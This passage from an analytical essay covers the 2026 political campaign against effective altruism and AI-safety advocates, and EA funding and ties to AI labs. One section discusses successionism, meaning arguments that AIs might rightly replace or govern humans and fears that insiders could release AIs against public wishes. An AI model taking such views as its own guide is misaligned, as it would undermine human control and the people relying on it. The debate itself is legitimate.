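That October, Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI from existing when it could have saved people was "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word for a safety delay, since regulators delay new medicines all the time, but the deaths would be real. In the earlier calculation, advanced AI could prevent a tenth of each year's deaths. If it could prevent half, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. Someone who put the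 whole risk at 0.1% should therefore reject even a one-year delay, while someone who put it at 10% might accept a long one if it made AI much safer.

Nobody knows how many deaths AI will prevent, though, and any figure is at least as speculative as the risk estimates accelerationists reject. ITIF points to breakthroughs AI is already driving in medicine and materials science. Most proposals for a slowdown would let people go on using existing models, so the benefits lost would be those of more capable models that companies hadn't yet built.

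Slower growth would also be expensive. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so one percentage point less growth in a single year would leave it about $300 billion smaller, and later growth would start from that lower level. Investors thought a slowdown would cost AI companies money. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

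US officials most often argue against a pause by pointing to China. If the United States paused for a year and China didn't, China might end up with better models, and so with an advantage in hacking, weapons and industry. The dangerous systems would still exist, but in a country where outsiders have less chance of inspecting them, so the United States would have given up its lead without making anyone safer.

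This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, but a weaker one against an international agreement, which OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted the government's help with. An agreement would require China to join and each side to be able to check on the other, and both are uncertain. Leading the race would also be of little value if the winner couldn't control what it had built.

The Trump administration has not always treated America's lead over China as so important. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, played a key part in a deal that let Nvidia sell AI chips to China, though China then blocked its companies from buying them. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, if selling China the chips is safe, it is hard to see why a short pause would be disastrous.

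### Sacks's charges against Anthropic

Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, turned these arguments into an attack on particular people. In August 2025 he said that the "doomer" story had already failed, because no single model had improved itself and left the others far behind. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* that Sacks thought humans were still in control. The leading models did have similar abilities at the time, but his confidence about self-improvement looks less justified now that AI does a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic.

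That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied the next day, 14 October, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

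Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, and safety rules could favor large companies in this way. Suppose a law requires tests and reports that cost $10 million a year. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that, but a start-up with 20 employees might have to close. The large company would then have fewer competitors, even if every safety concern it raised was sincere.

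The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that a week later Amodei also rejected the charge and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Amodei's best point was that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements. That answers the complaint about start-ups for this law, but not for every rule a company might ask for later.

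By November Sacks was calling the wider movement he opposed the "Doomer Industrial Complex". As Roytburg (2025) described it, Sacks blamed Americans' widespread distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists. People can also distrust AI without a billionaire's influence, because they fear for their jobs or their privacy.

In March 2026 Sacks agreed with Andreessen's 2024 complaint about an "absolutely horrifying" push by the Biden administration to centralise AI, and added that Biden's AI staff had since gone to work for Anthropic. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group. Voters are right to be wary when officials move to companies affected by their policies, and also when investors become officials. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* quotes a newspaper investigation that found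 Sacks's policies could bring companies such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales and had alarmed some of his White House colleagues. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account.

### September 2026

The administration had tied Anthropic to effective altruism well before September. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of cloaking itself in the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" while trying to strong-arm the military. The EA Forum post *Department of War* reproduces his statement. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), he was moving to designate the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Neither refusal was about extinction. Forlini quotes Hegseth's words, undated, among the September attacks,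 but they come from this earlier dispute.

The September attacks followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced in a post that had more than 150 million views within days. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that people easily fall into a "doom loop". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he said fears about extinction, mass unemployment and data centres had come together in "one well-written tweet". He thought markets, cooperation between companies and contact with government could reduce the potential harms. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. He had helped lead the failed negotiations with the company, and in February he had called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the think tank CFR.

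That week, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Amodei then called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The three would have been unlikely partners in a coordinated campaign, since they ran rival companies and Musk had sued Altman's.

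Trump, who was in Ireland, responded on 13 September by calling people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. The next day he posted a series of messages on his social network, Truth Social. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Trump compared these fears to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Trump also claimed that China's president had just promised to put nothing in AI's way, but did not say where the promise was made.

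In one post Trump mockingly asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That they would risk this is a good reason to take them seriously. It also conflicts with Sacks's theory, because a company wouldn't seek ruinous rules to make money. The two men could both be right only if they had different rules in mind. Anthropic can easily afford to write safety reports, but a real slowdown might cost it billions.

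Later that morning Trump phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Sacks was one of the hosts, according to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang put the president on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and he called the whole thing a hoax. When he added that opposition to AI helped "political people" and perhaps China, Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

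Huang was more careful when he spoke for himself. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science". But he also praised Coxon's courage and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Nvidia, which Huang runs, makes its money from chips that would go unsold if AI slowed down.

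The Department of War joined in on the same day. Its chief technology officer's account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes both remarks. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump. By 17 September the administration was running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

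A memo about the movement circulated in the White House the following week. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo named Amodei as one of the builders of the movement's network, though he denies being a member. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

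### Sankar's Leninist vanguard

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, made the most developed version of the September argument in The Free Press, also on 14 September. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) argues that the movement's money and ideas run through the institutions that build and govern AI, and that Americans deserve to know this. He objects that effective altruists won't put their own country, species or children first. He calls EA's doomsayers "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age", after Lenin's belief that a small group with special insight into the future had the right to make everyone else comply.

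One can share Sankar's worry without accepting the comparison. Few voters have heard of the donors who pay for AI policy research, and nobody elected them. The remedies could also require a lot of coercion. In the blog post *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar imagines how a state might enforce a limit on AI. It would have to look for hidden chip factories and investigate large uses of electricity, and the body with these powers might later decide that other technologies were too dangerous as well. Governments already monitor nuclear material without watching everybody, but computer chips are much more common than enriched uranium, so anyone who wants a global ban should explain how inspectors would avoid the outcome Haldar describes.

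But unlike Lenin's party, which seized power, AI campaigners write books and lobby legislators who can ignore them. Their opponents also spend money on politics. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. If hidden influence is the problem, both sides should have to disclose their donors.

### How effective altruists replied

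Abi Olvera, who attended an EA conference in 2017 while working as a diplomat, complained that people were judging the movement by its loudest minority. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that only one wing of the AI safety field puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 50%. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field do less dramatic work on subjects such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, and many people entered the field because of concern about AI rather than because of EA.

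The reply corrects the idea that effective altruists generally expect doom. It doesn't show that they are relaxed, since Toby Ord's 10% would be an alarming chance of catastrophe. Olvera also concedes to the critics that, after many conversations, Olvera suspects more people in the pessimistic wing believe in a smaller risk but "convey certainty to spur action". This is only one member's impression, but if it is correct, some campaigners are exaggerating, and other effective altruists are right to object.

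Olvera's other evidence comes from global health. GiveWell estimates that it has helped save about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries, through measures such as bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A. Effective altruists also helped ban pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. The memo's complaint about "foreigners over citizens" is therefore partly accurate, but many effective altruists would take it as a compliment, because a donation saves far more lives where medicine is scarce. They have also funded some work that benefits Americans, including campaigns for more housing and sewage testing for new diseases.

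All this makes it hard to believe that effective altruism exists mainly to spread fear. It doesn't show that the movement is right about AI, because people who choose malaria charities well can still be bad at forecasting technology. By September 2026 the people warning about AI also included the heads of companies that stood to lose a great deal from a slowdown. They did not need the movement's grants, though it may have influenced them.

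### The same charge from the left

Left-wing writers attacked effective altruism in the same weeks, sometimes in nearly the same words. The White House memo portrayed the movement as a cultish fringe. Torres had already called it a cult, and Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asked why the country was betting its economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought the movement's excesses were far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complained about.

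Both sides believe that a rich minority is using a philosophy to capture public policy, but they disagree about who benefits. Sacks thinks the philosophy helps Anthropic burden its smaller rivals. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) adds that much of the movement's money now goes to other effective altruists. Maréchal's criticism also applies to some accelerationists, because Musk's company SpaceX told investors that the industry was close to creating superintelligence, which Maréchal regards as hype too. Accelerationists tend to believe such promises and reject only the fears.

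The two camps disagree most clearly about regulation. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender want laws that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states that passed laws regulating the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project says Sacks wrote the order. Someone who agrees with both camps that effective altruists have too much influence must still decide whether the order countered regulatory capture or was another case of it.

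## The case that the movement is too close to the AI companies

Some people who think AI could well kill everyone still distrust effective altruists, because they think the movement has too many friends, jobs and investments at the companies it warns about. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, adds that the movement has become too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead. The essay came out on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

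Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, had made a similar complaint in September. Campaigners for a pause are often angrier. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told effective altruists in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that she had been a fool to try to influence people on the industry's "money and glory payroll". One reader objected that her earlier posts had helped persuade them to donate $30,000 to PauseAI. The replies also cited a survey in which only 5% of the EA Forum's users wanted to accelerate AI.

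The quarrel is partly about policy. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* describes one camp that tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies and another that wants binding standards, like those for new medicines. Effective altruists belong to both camps. Elmore suspects that a salary from an AI company influences which one a person joins.

### Money and staff

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the money would arrive over three years and that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. It also discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky,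 who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant replies that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that Sam Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. Both probably underrate how much the money mattered. OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion, but the company later said it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. If those figures are right, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the donations OpenAI received.

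The movement's ties to Anthropic are closer. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped start FLI, led its first funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put in $500 million the next year, though FTX's administrators sold that stake in 2024 to repay creditors. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was the 67th, and was once married to William MacAskill. In 2025 the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee of the body Anthropic set up to choose most of the company's directors.

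Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, as Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic too. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, its president. Karnofsky had disclosed the relationship years earlier, and none of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but the household income of one of the movement's most influential people now depended on an AI company.

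Career advice moved many less famous people the same way. *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, a 2022 essay by Timnit Gebru, criticized 80,000 Hours for putting technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommended careers. Many of the research jobs were at AI companies, where safety work can also improve the companies' products. Partly as safety research, Christiano helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use.

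### What Anthropic's listing could pay for

Anthropic is now a public company. It sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the close, the price had fallen to just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which still valued Anthropic at around $1.75 trillion.

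Émile Torres had predicted that the listing would bring the movement billions of dollars, and the size of the founders' pledges supports this. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with 1% of the company would hold about $17.5 billion in shares and would have to give away about $14 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had given away roughly $4 billion by 2025. The founders have not promised the money to effective altruist causes, but those causes will probably receive some of it.

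*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes a loop in which the movement sent people to AI companies, some of the companies made them rich, and their donations now support groups that evaluate and oversee those same companies. Nobody designed this loop, though donors and grant-makers do choose whom to fund.

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares, and a group campaigning to ban superintelligence asks it for $5 million. If the campaign lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $100 million. Its staff might approve the grant anyway. They might also find other reasons to turn it down, or the campaigners might expect a refusal and never apply.

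The listing also makes this problem easier to fix, because the foundation can now sell its shares and invest the money elsewhere. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. Donors who want people to trust their grants on AI policy should sell as much as possible as early as they can.

### Did the warning help to found the companies?

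Another charge is that people who warned about superhuman AI persuaded others to build it. Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies' founders. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Demis Hassabis had found their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

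Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he told Musk by email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Bostrom's book partly motivated OpenAI's founding. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had done more than anyone to accelerate the technology. He may have said this partly to provoke Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut him down, but it fits what he wrote in 2015.

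Yudkowsky's warning contained two claims, that superhuman AI would be the most powerful technology ever built and that it might kill everyone. An ambitious reader could accept both and conclude that he had better build it himself. Yudkowsky certainly didn't intend that. He and Nate Soares say in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that people with no corporate incentives were warning against a race years before the AI companies existed, and that the two of them spoke to Altman and Musk before OpenAI began.

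Anthropic's founders reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI, which they thought took safety too lightly. The warning therefore helped lead to the founding of all three companies, and Anthropic would be hard to imagine without it. It is much less clear that AI would be far less advanced today if nobody had given the warning. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for ordinary translation work, and large technology companies were already spending heavily on neural networks before OpenAI existed.

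This history also counts against the claim that the warning is a marketing trick. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that company heads were giving the warning before they had companies. The same fact shows that people can sincerely fear AI and still build it.

### AI successors to humanity

Hendrycks's main worry, set out in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), is that some of the people building AI may not mind if it replaces us. Total utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, no matter whose it is. If AIs could feel pleasure, and the electricity that supports one happy person could support a hundred equally happy AIs, a total utilitarian would have a reason to give the electricity to the AIs, even if people died out as a result. Hendrycks calls the belief that AIs should replace humans successionism.

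Under some definitions of existential risk, human extinction might not count if AIs survived. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If AIs outlived humanity and filled the galaxy with happy minds, that would be an hx-risk disaster but not an x-risk one. Most people who hear a warning about existential risk would be surprised to learn this.

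However, the people Hendrycks quotes as comfortable with human extinction are mostly accelerationists. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, said that if humans were holding the universe back, their extinction "would be OK". Larry Page, Google's co-founder, reportedly told Musk that digital life was the natural next step. Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans, and that the quarrel was one reason he helped start OpenAI.

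Hendrycks's examples from people closer to effective altruism are milder. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks a takeover by one person might be worse than a takeover by AI, but this compares two disasters. Bostrom and Carl Shulman discussed a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to AIs with an enormous capacity for wellbeing and the rest to humans. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. One ten-thousandth of the Milky Way would still include at least ten million stars, though he is right that humans would have little say over everything else.

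Hendrycks takes his numbers from Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher. Critch guesses that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AIs would be morally better, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one man's estimates, and they don't separate out effective altruists. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people with EA ties he names at Anthropic would endorse extinction. But he fears that if voters chose to keep AI under human control, utilitarians inside a company might think AIs would govern better and release them anyway. He gives no example of an employee trying this.

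Effective altruists replied to Hendrycks on their forum, in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One pointed out that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with human extinction. Another argued that even someone who wants happy AI successors should oppose a race, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals and might produce no happiness at all. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on If Anyone Builds It, where they expect a rush to superintelligence to leave lifeless galaxies. This is a good reason for a utilitarian to slow down now, but it would no longer apply if researchers learned to build reliably happy AIs.

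Resignation to AI rule may be more common than enthusiasm for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Voters who never agreed to either outcome might not be reassured that one is better than the other.

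### The case for working inside the companies

Defenders of these ties say that safety-minded employees can change what a company does. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. Anthropic also held to its limits on military use of its model, though doing so hurt the company considerably. But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while its rivals carried on.

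Hendrycks seems to accept part of this defence. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* describes him advising Musk's company xAI, which he expected to become a leading developer, for $1 a year and no shares. That seems a sensible way to gain influence without a financial stake, though few people could afford to do the same.

Defenders add that someone will build the technology anyway, so it should be someone careful. In testimony on openparliament.ca, David Krueger said company heads are scared and would like to see the race defused, but generally don't believe that anything can do it. The defenders' argument works only if the careful company replaces a careless one. In practice, Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not be alone, the Amodeis started Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI, and Musk then started xAI. The founders could all make the same argument, but each new company gave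 the others another rival.

Anthropic's leaders also say they aren't effective altruists. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was "a bit of an outdated" one. Many effective altruists found this evasive. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a broader trend of people dropping the label and saying only that they work on AI safety, and *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* criticizes much of the movement for adopting a "PR mentality" after FTX collapsed. People are entitled to change their minds, and most of Anthropic's money came from ordinary investors. But owning shares in Anthropic creates a conflict of interest whether or not the owner identifies as an effective altruist.

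Insiders don't always protect their shares, either. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to the movement before he joined OpenAI and Anthropic, and that his allies helped orchestrate the publicity when he resigned. Goertzel means this as an accusation, but he also reports that Coxon left two months before his equity vested. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly. If Goertzel is right about his background, an effective altruist gave up equity to attack the company that Williams thinks the movement can't oppose. Others may follow, since Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Yoshua Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at the leading companies to consider leaving.

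### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best test of influence from inside came when OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit and had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, but two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The board had six members, so Toner and McCauley needed their votes to remove him.

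Many people in the industry called Altman's firing an effective altruist coup. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later gave examples, including that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of development. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the movement would respond to a dangerous model, though it is better evidence of how much power the directors had.

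After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. The board asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

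OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

A defender can fairly say that the directors made mistakes. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and a better-prepared board might have won. Microsoft's offer also supports the claim that someone else would have continued the work. But if that is true, no board can stop the technology by firing one chief executive, and the pause campaigners are right that only rules binding every company could stop it. Employees can still improve a company's tests and safeguards. If Anthropic's trustees ever tried to replace its management, they would face staff and investors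 with about twenty times as much money at stake as OpenAI's staff and investors had in 2023.

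## How far the movement created the public alarm

Roytburg reported that when David Sacks accused effective altruists of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI, he pointed to the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who tracks the money behind AI warnings. Her figures show that the movement has spent a great deal on these warnings, but not how much of the alarm it caused. To determine that, we would need to know how worried people would be today if no effective altruist had ever given money to this cause or taken a job in it.

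Nobody can observe the past ten years without effective altruism, so nobody can know for certain how much of the public alarm the movement created. Its influence probably also varied across different parts of the alarm. For example, it could have done little to change what scientists believe and still have had a large effect on which bills legislators read.

Sociologists have long argued about similar cases. In the 1970s John McCarthy and Mayer Zald pointed out that plenty of people are unhappy about something at any time, so unhappiness alone can't explain why a movement grows when it does. Organisers also need money, staff and contacts, and gathering these is called resource mobilisation. McCarthy and Zald added that organisers sometimes create part of the discontent. Other sociologists study framing, which is how organisers describe a problem, its solution and the reason to act. The 2023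 extinction statement framed AI as a danger like nuclear war. If its organisers had compared AI to unsafe cars, readers might have thought of recalls and lawsuits rather than treaties.

### How the network works

Many people enter the network as students, through a university group, an online forum or the career advice of 80,000 Hours. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt quotes a 2018 post in which the Centre for Effective Altruism described its work as a funnel, with an "audience" at the wide end and "leadership" at the narrow one. The centre thought getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage. Sam Hilton, who organised EA groups, complained in 2020 that an 80,000 Hours coach seemed to have "a hidden agenda" to push Hilton towards AI.

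Recruits then need skills and an income. Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million to ARENA, a programme that trains engineers to do alignment research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months on technical safety research, and in *A Call for AI Safety Research* it encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics it listed. When the funders started, universities offered no degrees in the subject. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the funders therefore backed people without the usual credentials, and paid for forums where researchers could share work without formal peer review.

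Other grants pay for forecasts and surveys, which give journalists numbers to print, and for prizes, which attract people who might never apply for a research grant. These grants don't necessarily favour alarm. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its own views about AI.

Fellowships and think tanks take the ideas to government, and some donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has EA-linked funders, gives reporters grants to cover AI. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* uses the centre's own figures to calculate that the centre pays more than $7,600 per article on average and up to $20,000 for a single story. The Dossier is openly hostile to the centre and thinks the money "purposefully shapes" coverage. It may, but the size of the payments could also reflect the months that a long investigation can take.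 Showing an effect would require comparing the articles Tarbell paid for with others from the same newsrooms. Social media is a newer route. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on influencers who warn about AI and on the movement's donors. Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

These parts of the network support each other. A researcher who trained on a grant can publish on a forum, a forecaster can cite her, a think tank can hire her, and a reporter on a fellowship can quote her. All of them may be sincere and competent. But a reader who sees the same warning in a forecast, a policy paper and a newspaper may think they are independent sources when one foundation paid for them all.

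### What the grants add up to

Weiss-Blatt's best-known figure is her estimate that EA organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. It appeared in her Techdirt article *2023*, a review of what she calls the year of AI panic. She used the organisations' own websites and public databases of donations, and left out grants for more immediate problems such as privacy and disinformation. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest mainly from the FTX Future Fund, the movement's Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money.

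The total looks about right. Using Open Philanthropy's own figures, Campos and Schiff count $330 million in its grants to the field by 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* lists $336 million for 2017 to 2024, or about 12% of everything the foundation gave away. (The two totals must cover slightly different grants, since Open Philanthropy spent far more than $6 million on AI in 2024.) That leaves about $170 million for the other funders over nearly ten years, which is plausible given how rich Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried were.

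It is less clear what the money bought. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI helped to fund AI development. The Washington Examiner reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) that Open Philanthropy also gave $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) between 2019 and 2021. If the $330 million includes all of that, nearly 30% of it went to one think tank, which is best known for research on subjects such as China's chip industry and whose reports have alarmed few people.

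The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, fits the critics' account much better. Weiss-Blatt found that more than 90% of its funds came from Open Philanthropy. Yet Open Philanthropy followed its April 2023 support with what it called an "exit grant", meant to cover about one more year of costs. A funder determined to frighten the public would be unlikely to stop supporting the grantee that had been most successful at publicising the risk, though Open Philanthropy may have expected other donors to take over.

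Weiss-Blatt's total also omits a gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth about $665 million on paper. The institute later published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Weiss-Blatt writes that Elon Musk provided nearly 90% of the institute's funds, but that can't be true of its lifetime total if Buterin's gift is included. Buterin has also supported effective altruist causes, so whether his gift was "EA money" depends on how broadly one defines the movement.

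Spending has grown quickly since then. Manifund, a charity funding platform, reports that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 and another 75 worth $240.6 million for part of 2026. Together these exceed the total Weiss-Blatt counted over almost a decade. This money came too late to have caused the alarm of 2023, but it may help explain why the subject stayed in the news.

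The field depends on one large donor, Coefficient Giving, which acknowledges this and has written that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source. Someone whose salary depends on one foundation may hesitate to tell it that the danger is exaggerated, or that the danger is worse than it thinks and its friends at AI companies should stop.

### Fellows in Congress and drafts from RAND

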